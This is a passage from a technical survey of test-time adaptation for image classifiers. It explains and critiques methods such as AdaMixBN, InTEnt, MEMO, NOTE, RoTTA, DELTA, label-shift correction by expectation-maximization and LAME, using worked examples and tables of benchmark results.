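Here d_st is the distance between the source and batch statistics, d_t is the distance from one image's statistics to the batch statistics, and d_s is the distance from that image's statistics to the source statistics. If all three equal 1, α is 0.5. If the source is farther away, with d_st = d_s = 3 and d_t = 1, α falls to 0.25. The layer gives the source statistics less weight when the shift is large compared with the variation between images, whereas Su and colleagues' method gives them more weight in layers with a large shift.

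The formula breaks down with a single image. The batch statistics are then the image's own statistics, so d_t = 0 and d_s = d_st, which makes α zero. The source statistics therefore get no weight, even though they matter most when there is only one image.

On PACS, a benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, BN adaptation with batches of four lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.4% to 68.4%. AdaMixBN remained more accurate than the source model at that batch size. With larger batches, AdaMixBN averaged 72.8% over PACS and three similar benchmarks. A constant source share of 0.8 averaged 72.7%, so adjusting the share automatically added very little. However, a user would need labels to find that constant.

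Training γ and β on top of mixed statistics can be harmful, because the updates change the features while the source statistics stay fixed. In one test on PACS, such training cut accuracy from 83.4% to 65.0%. Zhang and colleagues therefore fold the source statistics into γ and β before training:

γ′ = γσ_t / √(ασ_s² + (1 − α)σ_t²)

β′ = β + γ′α(μ_t − μ_s)/σ_t

The layer then normalizes with the batch statistics and applies γ′ and β′. Its output is initially the same as before, but training after this change raised accuracy to 85.0%.

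### Averaging predictions for one medical image

A hospital may have only one scan from an unfamiliar machine. Dong, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt*, studied networks that mark the pixels belonging to an organ, blood vessel or other structure. No single mixture of source and test statistics worked best for every shift, so InTEnt uses several:

1. Run the network six times, with source shares of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.
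2. For each prediction, compute the entropy separately for pixels labeled as the structure and pixels labeled as background, and average the two. This keeps a large, easy background from dominating.
3. Average the six predictions, giving more weight to those with lower entropy.

Dong and colleagues scale the weights so that the largest is always e (about 2.7) times the smallest, so the result can't depend on one prediction alone.

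The experiments covered 24 shifts between hospitals or datasets, using spinal cord scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. Adaptation restarted from the source model for each image. The table gives the average Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes.

| Strategy | Dice score (%) |
|---|---|
| Source statistics only | 64.0 |
| Test image's statistics only | 68.8 |
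| Best fixed mixture (source share 0.4) | 71.2 |
| Prediction with the lowest entropy | 69.4 |
| Plain average of the six predictions | 71.4 |
| InTEnt's weighted average | 71.7 |

Selecting the prediction with the lowest entropy was the worst way to combine the six. Weighting by entropy added only 0.3 points to the plain average, so most of InTEnt's gain comes from using several mixtures. Statistics from a single image also worked much better here than in the ImageNet-C experiment. Medical scans of the same body part show similar structures in similar places, so one scan may represent the others fairly well.

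Gradient-based methods made little difference. With the same normalization statistics, Tent, SAR and other methods usually changed the score by less than one point.

### Marginal entropy

Even with better normalization statistics, minimizing entropy on a single image is not a reliable way to correct a wrong prediction. A gradient step on the image's logits can't change the predicted class. With two classes, no small step that lowers the entropy can change it, whichever parameters are updated. With more classes, updating parameters inside the network could change the prediction, but the loss does not favor the correct class.

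Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) create a small batch from the input itself. Their method, *MEMO*, has five steps:

1. Make several altered views of the input, for example by cropping it or changing its colors.
2. Run the network on every view and average the predicted probabilities.
3. Compute the entropy of this average, called the marginal entropy.
4. Update the network to reduce it.
5. Predict the label of the original input, then restore the source model.

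The workshop version, *Test Time Robustification of Deep Models via Adaptation and Augmentation*, specifies that the update changes all the model's parameters, unlike Tent's.

Suppose one view gives truck and bus the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, while their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.693. Minimizing the entropy of each view separately would make the first prediction certainly truck and the second certainly bus, so the entropy of their average would still be 0.693.

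In general, let p_b be the prediction for view b, and p̄ the average over B views. Then

H(p̄) = −(1/B) Σ_b Σ_c p_bc ln p̄_c

Writing ln p̄_c as ln p_bc − ln(p_bc / p̄_c) splits this into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/B) Σ_b H(p_b) + (1/B) Σ_b KL(p_b ‖ p̄)

The first part is the mean entropy, and the second measures how much the views disagree with their average. In the example, the disagreement is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368, and 0.325 + 0.368 = 0.693. Reducing marginal entropy therefore favors confident predictions that agree across views.

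The two views in the example are balanced, so the gradient is zero. Adding a third view of (0.8, 0.2) makes the average (0.6, 0.4), and a step on the logits now moves all three views towards "truck". This corrects the original prediction if it was "bus" and the object is a truck. If most views are wrong in the same way, the update strengthens the error. SHOT's diversity term, by contrast, raises the entropy of the average prediction over many images.

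Zhang, Levine and Finn tested two ordinary ResNets, two robust ResNet-50s and a robust vision transformer, and reported accuracy gains of 1 to 8 points. The error of a 26-layer ResNet fell from 22.5% to 19.6% on CIFAR-10-C, from 18.4% to 14.7% on CIFAR-10.1 (where Tent had brought no improvement), and from 9.2% to 7.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Creating the views with standard augmentations instead of AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-10-C slightly, to 20.2%.

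In the medical tests, MEMO raised the average Dice score from 64.0% to 65.5%, but lowered it to 63.4% when it used only source statistics. The gain apparently came from giving the test image's own statistics a weight of 1/16, not from minimizing marginal entropy.

For each input, *MEMO* runs a forward and a backward pass for every view, plus a final forward pass. It does not report the total computation, but if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass, using 32 views takes roughly as much as 97 ordinary predictions. Test-time prompt tuning applies a similar loss to vision-language models, but changes the text prompt instead of the network.

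### Equal entropy but different accuracy

A model can also adapt to one image at a time without resetting between images. Each update follows a single image, but successive images constrain one another because they update the same parameters. In a July 2026 study, Shamsi and colleagues used this setting for their five DeYO runs with a vision transformer on zoom blur. The table gives each run's result.

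| Final entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.241 | 34.6 |
| 0.244 | 37.5 |
| 0.245 | 41.8 |
| 0.247 | 45.1 |
| 0.249 | 32.9 |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would give 34.6% accuracy, less than the average of 38.4%. The correlation between entropy and accuracy is only 0.12, although five runs are too few to estimate it well. Stopping adaptation at a set entropy level would have a similar weakness, because runs with almost the same entropy can differ in accuracy by more than ten points. The runs also ended at different parameters, on average 0.92 from the source parameters and 0.51 from one another.

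Zoom blur was an extreme case for this network, with a standard deviation between runs of 4.8 points, compared with at most 1.7 on the other 14 corruptions. Plain Tent scored 49.1% on zoom blur, better than all five DeYO runs. Entropy is therefore not always such a poor guide, but without labels a user can't tell which corruption will cause this problem.

The study's multi-hypothesis method averages the predictions from several adapted copies of the normalization parameters, and these tests used three copies. According to the text, the method penalizes copies that respond alike to changes in the input, but the printed formula for this penalty has a minus sign that would reward the similarity.

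With single images, the transformer's average accuracy was 60.6% with DeYO, 62.2% with three copies and 63.1% with this penalty. Using three copies thus added 1.6 points, although the study's text gives the gain as 2.2. Zoom blur and contrast account for about half of the full 2.6-point gain, which suggests that averaging mainly helps where DeYO is unstable. Also training each copy on flipped versions of the image raised accuracy to 64.7%.

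### Requirements and failures

The table compares what the methods need. None of them needs source images or labels at test time.

| Method | Input for one prediction | Kept between inputs | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixNorm | One image and one altered copy | Running statistics | Two forward passes |
| Running average mixed with source | A batch of any size | Running statistics and source shares | Two forward passes |
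| AdaMixBN without training | At least two images | Nothing | One forward pass |
| InTEnt | One image | Nothing | Six forward passes, 0.06 seconds in total |
| MEMO | One image and several views | Nothing | Forward and backward passes for every view |
| Three adapted copies | One image or a batch | Three sets of normalization parameters | About 2.6 times DeYO's running time |

In a timing test on 50,000 images, the three copies with the gradient penalty took 351 seconds, DeYO took 134, and the source model took 79.

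Several methods still do worse than no adaptation in some conditions. With single images, the running average alone had a higher error than the source model on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C. When adapting to one image at a time, Tent improved the vision transformer's average accuracy but lowered its accuracy on snow from 15.9% to 8.8% and on frost from 26.5% to 15.9%.

Changing the normalization statistics did not help networks trained on spinal cord scans from one of the four hospitals. The source model had a Dice score of 72.9% on the other hospitals' scans. All five mixtures containing test statistics scored lower, as did every way of combining the six predictions, including InTEnt's weighted average at 71.4%. SAR scored slightly higher than the source model, at 73.5%, but only when it kept the source statistics.

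## Label shift, class imbalance and correlated streams

Even a batch of 64 images gives misleading statistics if nearly all of them show trucks. Three different conditions can cause this:

- **Changed frequencies.** Label shift affects the whole stream. A car that now drives mainly through a town meets more cyclists all year.
- **Missing classes.** The stream contains only some of the classes that the model knows. A car that never leaves the motorway meets no cyclists at all.
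- **Runs.** Classes arrive in blocks, as in video, though each may have its usual share overall. The car waits behind a truck for a minute and then passes a row of parked vans.

The conditions can overlap, and which one applies may depend on the time span. A day of driving can contain the usual share of trucks while one minute of it contains only trucks. The SAR experiments with one class per stage are an extreme case of runs of a single class.

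### How a skewed batch moves the boundary

Suppose one channel separates trucks from buses. Its values center on +1 for trucks and −1 for buses, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the boundary is at 0. A truck is misclassified only if its value falls more than two standard deviations below the truck mean. The same holds for buses in the other direction, so the error is 2.3%.

Now suppose that trucks make up 90% of a batch. The batch mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and BN adaptation without source statistics subtracts it from every value. An image now needs an original value above 0.8 to be classified as a truck. About 34% of trucks fall below that threshold and almost no buses exceed it, so the error rises to about 31%, though no input has changed. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation doesn't affect the error, because it doesn't change the sign of any value. In a batch of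 only trucks, the boundary runs through the middle of the class, and half of them are classified as buses.

The boundary also moves in the wrong direction. Trucks are nine times as common as buses in this batch, so an ambiguous image is more likely to show a truck. The best boundary is therefore at −0.27, where the error is only 1.2%.

In real networks, which have many channels and classes, the order of the images matters much more than a moderate change in class frequencies. Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, created the two conditions separately on CIFAR-100-C. To change the frequencies, they resampled the images so that the rarest class had a tenth as many as the most common one. To create runs of the same class, they divided the stream into ten pieces and drew each class's shares of the pieces from a Dirichlet distribution. A smaller concentration parameter makes a class's images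 cluster more in the same piece.

The source model's accuracy was about 53%. BN adaptation scored 64.6% on a balanced, well-mixed stream and 64.3% when class frequencies changed, but 49.0% when images arrived in runs of the same class at a concentration of 0.5, and 35.2% at 0.1. However, the change in frequencies was mild, because with 100 classes and a tenfold range in frequency, the most common class makes up only about 2.5% of the stream, and a batch of 200 images still contains many classes.

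Adaptation can also reduce accuracy on natural streams. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, found that BN adaptation raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%, and Tent to 39.6%, on consecutive frames from a driving dataset with artificial rain. Zhao and colleagues found that BN adaptation lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 51.4% on segments of YouTube videos.

### What the entropy term adds

Entropy minimization can add a lasting bias to the error caused by the recomputed statistics. If most images in a batch show trucks, most of the gradients raise the logit for truck. Because all images share β, the update also raises that logit for the few buses in the batch and for every later image.

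*Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, a 2026 conference paper by Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues, derives the direction of this drift. For each class k, let v_k be the gradient of that class's logit with respect to β. When class c dominates the stream, each step adds a positive multiple of v_c to β. This raises the logit of c in proportion to ‖v_c‖² and changes the logit of any other class k in proportion to v_k · v_c.

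The derivation treats the layers after β as linear and concludes that class c gains the most, but this conclusion needs a further condition. If v_c = (1, 0) and v_k = (2, 1), for example, class k would gain twice as much as class c. In their experiment, a small network adapted to noisy handwritten digits of a single class. Its accuracy on all ten digits rose at first and then declined, while the features of the other digits moved towards those of the digit used for adaptation.

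Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by counting predictions on 10,000 noisy CIFAR-100 images, 100 per class. With steady normalization statistics and no gradient steps, the most predicted class received 122 more predictions than the least predicted class on a well-mixed stream. Adding entropy minimization raised accuracy from 58.0% to 62.2%, but also increased the difference to 270. When images of the same class arrived in runs, the difference reached 469, and entropy minimization improved accuracy by only 0.4 points.

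How much of the damage comes from recomputing the statistics and how much from minimizing entropy depends on the length of the stream. When Gong and colleagues adapted to each CIFAR-10-C corruption separately, with each class arriving in runs, BN adaptation raised the error from 42.3% to 73.4%, and Tent added only 3 points more. In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) also used runs, but went through all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C without resetting the model. The error was 52.9% for BN adaptation and 92.8% for Tent. Tent's errors in γ and β accumulate from batch to batch, whereas BN adaptation recomputes its statistics for each batch.

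### NOTE: correcting the statistics of single images

NOTE classifies each image separately, so its neighbors in the stream can't distort its normalization. It uses the stored statistics unless those of the image differ from them significantly. Let μ and σ be a channel's stored mean and standard deviation, and m the mean of the image's own values at L positions. If those values were independent draws from the source distribution, the standard error of m would be s = σ/√L. NOTE normalizes with

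- μ, if m lies within 4s of μ
- m − 4s, if m is higher than that
- m + 4s, if m is lower than that

The variance gets the same treatment, with a standard error of σ²√(2/(L − 1)).

With 64 positions, μ = 0 and σ = 1, the margin 4s is 0.5. If an image has a mean of 0.3, NOTE keeps the stored mean of 0. If fog raises the image's mean to 2, NOTE uses 1.5. The correction removes most of a large shift but preserves small differences, which may help to tell a truck from a bus.

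The margin is often too narrow because positions in an image are correlated. With 3,136 positions, it is only 0.07σ, well below the standard error of 0.32σ in the earlier single-image example, so many clear images would trigger a correction. The network can adjust to these corrections because it trains with the same layers, but the need for this training means that NOTE doesn't work with an arbitrary existing network.

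To update the network, NOTE keeps a memory of 64 images, sorted by predicted class. Once the memory is full, it handles each new image as follows:

1. If the predicted class is not among the most numerous in memory, the image replaces a random one from a most numerous class.
2. Otherwise, it replaces a random image of its own class with probability (number of that class in memory) / (number of that class seen so far).

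If the memory holds ten trucks, the most of any class, and the car has seen 500 trucks, a new truck has a 2% chance of entering. Trucks seen early and late are therefore about equally likely to be in the memory. After every 64 images, NOTE moves its stored statistics 1% of the way towards those of the memory and takes one gradient step on γ and β to reduce prediction entropy.

The table gives the percentage of images misclassified by a ResNet-18 at the highest severity. The CIFAR runs use a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, and the ImageNet-C stream is sorted by class.

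| Method | CIFAR-10-C, runs | CIFAR-10-C, mixed | CIFAR-100-C, runs | CIFAR-100-C, mixed | ImageNet-C, sorted | ImageNet-C, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| BN adaptation | 73.4 | 21.6 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 76.0 |
| Tent | 76.4 | 18.8 | 66.9 | 40.3 | 96.9 | 76.0 |
| NOTE | 21.1 | 20.1 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |

On the two CIFAR benchmarks, the order of the images hardly affects NOTE, but Tent is better than NOTE when the stream is well mixed. Much of NOTE's advantage comes from its normalization layers. A network with these layers and no updates had 24.6% error on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary network. Balancing the memory by class mattered little. A memory that sampled evenly over time, regardless of class, gave errors of 20.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.2% on CIFAR-100-C.

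On the rainy driving frames, NOTE had an error of 10.9%, compared with 12.3% for the source model. Results varied between runs by more than this difference, so the improvement is uncertain. When recognizing people's activities from motion-sensor data, NOTE lowered the error from 62.6% to 51.0%.

### RoTTA: slow statistics and a teacher

Yuan, Xie and Li's method, RoTTA, works with ordinary pretrained networks. It starts from the source statistics and moves them 5% of the way towards the memory's statistics at each update. It uses the resulting values for every prediction.

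RoTTA's memory also holds 64 images and divides the space equally among the predicted classes. When it has to discard one, it removes the image with the highest score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−A/64)) + H / ln C

A is the image's age, measured by the number of images that have arrived since it did, and H is the entropy of its prediction. The memory therefore discards old and uncertain images first. With 100 classes, it can hold at most one image of each class.

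RoTTA trains a student network to match a teacher's predictions instead of minimizing entropy. The student sees more strongly altered versions of the images in memory, and older images count less. The teacher's parameters then move 0.1% of the way towards the student's, so a bad update has little immediate effect on the teacher.

The table gives error rates for the stream of 15 corruptions at the highest severity, with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1. The last three rows are for versions of RoTTA with one part changed.

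| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| BN adaptation | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| Tent | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |
| RoTTA with batch statistics | 75.4 | 51.3 |
| RoTTA without the memory | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| RoTTA with entropy minimization | 78.2 | 95.0 |

NOTE's error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to errors that build up as conditions change. RoTTA failed when entropy minimization replaced its teacher, so neither a balanced memory nor steady statistics alone can make entropy minimization safe.

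Gains were smaller on DomainNet, whose images include photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. A network trained on clip art had an average error of 69.0% on the other styles without adaptation and 67.7% with RoTTA.

### DELTA: renormalizing and reweighting

DELTA adds two changes to an existing method such as Tent. One of them replaces the batch statistics with moving averages over the test stream, in a way that suits gradient steps. A layer first normalizes a value v with the batch mean μ_b and standard deviation σ_b, then rescales and shifts the result:

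output = r(v − μ_b)/σ_b + d

with r = σ_b/σ_a and d = (μ_b − μ_a)/σ_a, where μ_a and σ_a are the moving averages. Substituting r and d shows that the output equals (v − μ_a)/σ_a.

In the example of trucks and buses, suppose the moving averages describe a balanced mixture, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.12. The batch with 90% trucks has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.78. Normalizing a truck at 0.5 with the batch statistics gives −0.38, which is on the buses' side. DELTA uses the moving averages instead and gives 0.45, which keeps the truck on the correct side.

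DELTA treats r and d as constants but lets the gradient pass through the batch statistics μ_b and σ_b, so each update accounts for the normalization. When Zhao and colleagues ran Tent with plain moving averages, its accuracy on a well-mixed CIFAR-100-C stream fell from 68.5% to 21.8%. With DELTA's formula, it was 68.8%. They attribute the drop to a gradient that ignores the normalization, which lets the parameters grow without limit. The same problem may have contributed to RoTTA's failure with entropy minimization.

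DELTA's other change weights each image by the inverse of its predicted class's recent frequency, much as DSBR does. When the noisy CIFAR-100 images arrived in runs, this reduced the difference in prediction counts between the most and least predicted classes from 469 to 165 and raised accuracy from 57.1% to 60.4%.

The next table gives accuracy averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The source model scored about 53% on CIFAR-100-C and 18% on ImageNet-C.

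| Stream | CIFAR-100-C, Tent | CIFAR-100-C, Tent with DELTA | ImageNet-C, Tent | ImageNet-C, Tent with DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, mixed | 68.7 | 69.5 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| Frequencies up to 10:1, mixed | 67.7 | 68.5 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| Balanced, runs (concentration 0.5) | 49.7 | 68.5 | 22.1 | 43.1 |
| Balanced, runs (concentration 0.1) | 33.7 | 67.1 | 12.1 | 40.3 |
| Frequencies up to 20:1, runs (0.5) | 50.2 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 41.9 |

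When classes come in runs, the moving averages account for most of the improvement. In the last row, they alone raised Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 22.5% to 39.6%, while class weights alone raised it only to 24.8%.

An entropy filter can also reduce accuracy when images of the same class arrive in runs. On a balanced, mixed ImageNet-C stream, EATA's entropy filter and weights gave 44.3% accuracy, compared with Tent's 42.7%. With runs at a concentration of 0.1, they gave 4.1%, compared with Tent's 12.1%, probably because the most confident images came from classes that the model already favored. Adding DELTA raised the 4.1% to 43.2%.

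On the YouTube videos, DELTA raised Tent's accuracy from 51.7% to 75.7%. That is only 1.7 points above the source model, so most of the improvement restored accuracy that Tent had lost.

### Correcting predictions for new class frequencies

The methods so far try to keep a skewed stream from distorting the network. But a real change in class frequencies is also useful information, because it should affect how the model decides ambiguous cases. If the appearance of each class stays the same, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction to the output. Multiply each probability by the new frequency of its class divided by the old one, then rescale so that the results sum to one:

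p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × q(y) / p(y)

Here p(y) is a class's frequency in training and q(y) is its frequency now. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of trucks and buses gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for bus, and the traffic is now 10% trucks and 90% buses. Multiplying each probability by q(y)/p(y) gives 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12 for truck and 0.4 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72 for bus. Dividing by their sum gives 0.14 and 0.86, so the prediction changes to "bus". The same formula raises the risk of illness in the earlier outbreak example from 7% to 47%, and it moves the boundary in the one-channel example to −0.27.

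A deployed system rarely knows the new frequencies. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate them from the unlabeled inputs by expectation-maximization:

1. Start with the training frequencies.
2. Correct every prediction with the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate, and repeat from step 2 until it settles.

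Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of trucks and buses gives "truck" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and 80 out of 100 test images get 0.9. The average prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% trucks. Correcting the predictions with this estimate and averaging again gives 82%, then 85%, and the estimate settles at 87.5%. With that share of trucks, the expected fraction of images that get 0.9 is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8, which matches the observed 80 out of 100.

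Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with two equally common classes and tested them on samples with different class proportions. All figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| True share of one class | Estimated share | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction | Accuracy using the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
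| 30 | 33.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| 50 | 49.2 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| 90 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

They also describe a test of whether the frequencies have changed, which compares the likelihood of the inputs under the estimated and original frequencies. In their experiment, the test detected every change in all ten runs and gave no false alarm at 50%. A system could use it to decide when to leave the predictions unadjusted.

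The method needs well-calibrated probabilities. If an overconfident model had given "truck" 0.99 instead of 0.6 in the example above, the corrected probability would still be 0.92. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* therefore calibrates the model on held-out source data first. It also proves that the likelihood is concave, so expectation-maximization can't get stuck in a local maximum, a possibility that Saerens and colleagues had raised.

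The paper recommends setting p(y) to the model's average prediction on held-out source data rather than to the share of labels in each class. Suppose half of the source images show trucks but the model's predictions average 60% "truck". If the estimate started at 50%, the first step would raise it to 60% even if the test data had the same distribution as the source data. Starting the estimate at 60% avoids this false change.

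The correction can do harm under covariate shift. In the earlier severe-fog example, expectation-maximization would wrongly count the many "geyser" predictions as a real increase in geysers, and the correction would then favor that class even more.

The extension in *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) covers changes in how often a class occurs together with another attribute, such as a disease with a patient's sex. The network learns to predict every combination of class and attribute, and expectation-maximization estimates how common each combination is in the test data. Summing the corrected probabilities over the attribute gives the class prediction. Training requires attribute labels. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues likewise warn that the extension is unlikely to help with other covariate shifts.

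One study trained a classifier on chest X-rays in which sex and disease were strongly associated, then varied the association at test time. The unadapted model became less accurate as the association moved further from its level in the training data. Models trained to ignore sex stayed about as accurate throughout, and the adapted model was more accurate than both.

On Waterbirds, where the most common pairing of bird and background fell from 73% of images in training to 39% in the test, average accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for a standard model. On a set of online comments, where the most common combination became more common, accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for the standard model. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model specialized in the largest group performs better under this shift.

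### When some classes never appear

Weerasinghe and colleagues use class frequencies inside the entropy loss instead of correcting the output. They add the logarithm of each class's estimated frequency π_k to its logit before computing the entropy:

z′_k = z_k + ln π_k

The estimate comes from counts of predicted classes. Taking the square root of each count makes the estimate less extreme, and a running average gives 90% of the weight to the latest batch.

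Suppose the model gives truck and bus probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their estimated frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1. The adjusted probabilities are then 0.95 and 0.05. Because this prediction is closer to certainty, the gradient for the truck logit shrinks from −0.18 to −0.13. As the estimate approaches a single class, adaptation almost stops for images of that class, which limits the drift in β.

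In the main test, a ResNet-50 adapted to 150,000 corrupted images from only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives its accuracy on separate images from all 1,000 classes, averaged over adaptation. The paper lists these figures under the highest corruption severity in one table and the middle severity in another, but the source model's 18.0% accuracy matches other results at the highest severity.

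| Method | Original loss | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | not applicable |
| Tent | 23.7 | 34.4 |
| EATA | 25.9 | 29.4 |
| DeYO | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| SAR | 32.6 | 34.5 |

Tent's accuracy rose early and then fell, and its peak was on average 64% higher than its mean over the run. With the adjusted loss, the difference was 5%. The adjustment had less effect on CIFAR-100-C with a single visible class, where it raised Tent's accuracy from 62.1% to 64.0% and left SAR's at 69.4%.

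### When the stream really is unbalanced

A method that prevents collapse by forcing balanced predictions can cause errors when the classes are imbalanced. If 90% of the vehicles are trucks and the method labels only half of the vehicles "truck", at least 40% of its answers are wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing DELTA's class weights with other remedies, while keeping its moving averages and EATA's entropy filter. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, again averaged over classes.

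| Remedy | Balanced, mixed | Balanced, runs | 10:1, mixed | 20:1, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELTA's class weights | 49.9 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Weak penalty for unequal predictions | 47.6 | 39.9 | 46.6 | 36.5 |
| Strong penalty for unequal predictions | 48.9 | 27.7 | 43.1 | 22.5 |
| Logit adjustment | 42.2 | 28.6 | 43.1 | 27.5 |

The strong penalty works almost as well as DELTA on the balanced, mixed stream but lowers accuracy by about 20 points when images of the same class arrive in runs. It hurts performance even on a measure that gives rare classes equal weight. DELTA's weights are safer because they only limit how much each class influences the update, so the model can still predict "truck" for every image if every image shows one.

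Logit adjustment did badly here, although it helped in Weerasinghe and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues suspect that small batches give poor estimates of the class frequencies. The two studies also used different streams and estimated the frequencies differently, so their results are hard to compare.

The adjusted loss can also push correct predictions of a rare class towards errors. Suppose the estimated frequencies are 90% trucks and 10% buses, and the model correctly gives a bus a probability of 0.6. The adjustment turns the truck and bus probabilities from (0.4, 0.6) into (0.86, 0.14), so the entropy step raises the logit for truck instead of bus.

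## Adapting without backpropagation

Some adaptation methods don't need backpropagation, the backward pass that computes how the loss depends on each parameter. BN adaptation changes only a model's normalization statistics, and correcting predictions for new class frequencies changes only its outputs. Other methods reassign labels within a batch, replace the final classifier, or search for a helpful addition to the input.

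One reason to avoid backpropagation is that it needs more memory, since the system must store the layers' intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them. With a vision transformer and batches of 64 images, ordinary prediction uses 819 MB and Tent uses 5,165 MB.

Another reason is that many deployed networks are quantized, meaning they store numbers with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient vanishes as it passes back through the layers. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) also notes that the integer routines on devices running these networks don't include a backward pass, and that new weights would have to be quantized again or kept as full-precision copies.

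### Changing the outputs: LAME

Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, leave the whole network frozen and correct its predictions one batch at a time. Their method, LAME, chooses new class probabilities that stay close to the model's own but agree among images with similar features. Let q_i be the model's probabilities for image i and z_i the new ones. LAME minimizes

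L = Σ_i KL(z_i ‖ q_i) − Σ_i Σ_j w_ij z_i · z_j

The affinity w_ij is 1 if image i is among the k nearest neighbors of image j in feature space, and 0 otherwise. The second term favors giving neighbors the same label. Without it, the solution would be z_i = q_i, the original predictions.

The second term ties all the images together, so LAME solves the problem in repeated steps:

1. Hold the neighbors' current probabilities fixed, which makes the second term linear in z_i.
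2. Add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative for each class k to zero: ln z_ik + 1 − ln q_ik − Σ_j w_ij z_jk + λ = 0.
3. Solve for z_ik and rescale:

z_ik ← q_ik exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk) / Σ_c q_ic exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jc)

Strictly, linearizing the second term gives twice this exponent, because each pair of images appears twice in the sum. The published update therefore weights agreement half as much as the printed objective does. Boudiaf and colleagues prove that the steps converge if the affinity matrix is positive semidefinite, but nearest-neighbor affinities don't always meet this condition.

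Suppose three foggy images are neighbors of one another, and the model gives them "truck" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with the rest going to "bus". For the third image, the neighbors' probabilities sum to 1.7 for truck and 0.3 for bus. Before rescaling, its new values are 0.4 × e^1.7 = 2.19 for truck and 0.6 × e^0.3 = 0.81 for bus, so its truck probability rises from 0.4 to 0.73. The same step raises the other two to 0.93 and 0.88. With more steps, the third settles at about 0.81.

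This corrects an error if the third image shows a truck and creates one if it shows a bus. When a car waits behind a truck, nearly every image in the batch shows the same class, so an image's neighbors usually share its class. In a well-mixed batch of 64 images from 1,000 equally common classes, an image has only about a 6% chance of sharing its class with any other. Its nearest neighbors almost always belong to other classes, but LAME still pulls their labels together.

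When related images arrived together, LAME raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.7 points on average, and by up to 15 points on ImageNet-V2 sorted by class. On well-mixed streams, it was at worst about half a point below the source model. In a later test with a vision transformer, LAME lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.5% to 54.1%, including a drop from 32.6% to 24.7% on the contrast corruption.

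### How sensitive Tent is to its settings

Boudiaf and colleagues designed LAME after finding that methods like Tent depend heavily on hyperparameters such as the learning rate. They built 12 validation scenarios from three datasets, with balanced or skewed classes and with images mixed or grouped. When they tuned Tent on one scenario and used it on another, its accuracy was up to 66 points below the source model's. On one stream sorted by class, entropy fell at all three learning rates but the model collapsed at two of them, so a user watching only the entropy would have missed the collapse.

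They then chose one group of settings for each method, the one with the best average over the 12 scenarios for a ResNet-50. They kept these settings for seven new scenarios and for other networks, with these average accuracies:

| Network | Source model | Tent | LAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for tuning | 52.1 | 49.7 | 55.7 |
| ResNet-50 from another public library | 53.4 | 28.5 | 57.7 |
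| ResNet-18 | 47.3 | 28.6 | 51.5 |
| Vision transformer | 67.7 | 54.0 | 71.2 |

Tent's settings for one ResNet-50 were unsuitable even for a second one trained on the same images with minor differences. LAME has little to tune, since the main choice is whether to set k to 1, 3 or 5.

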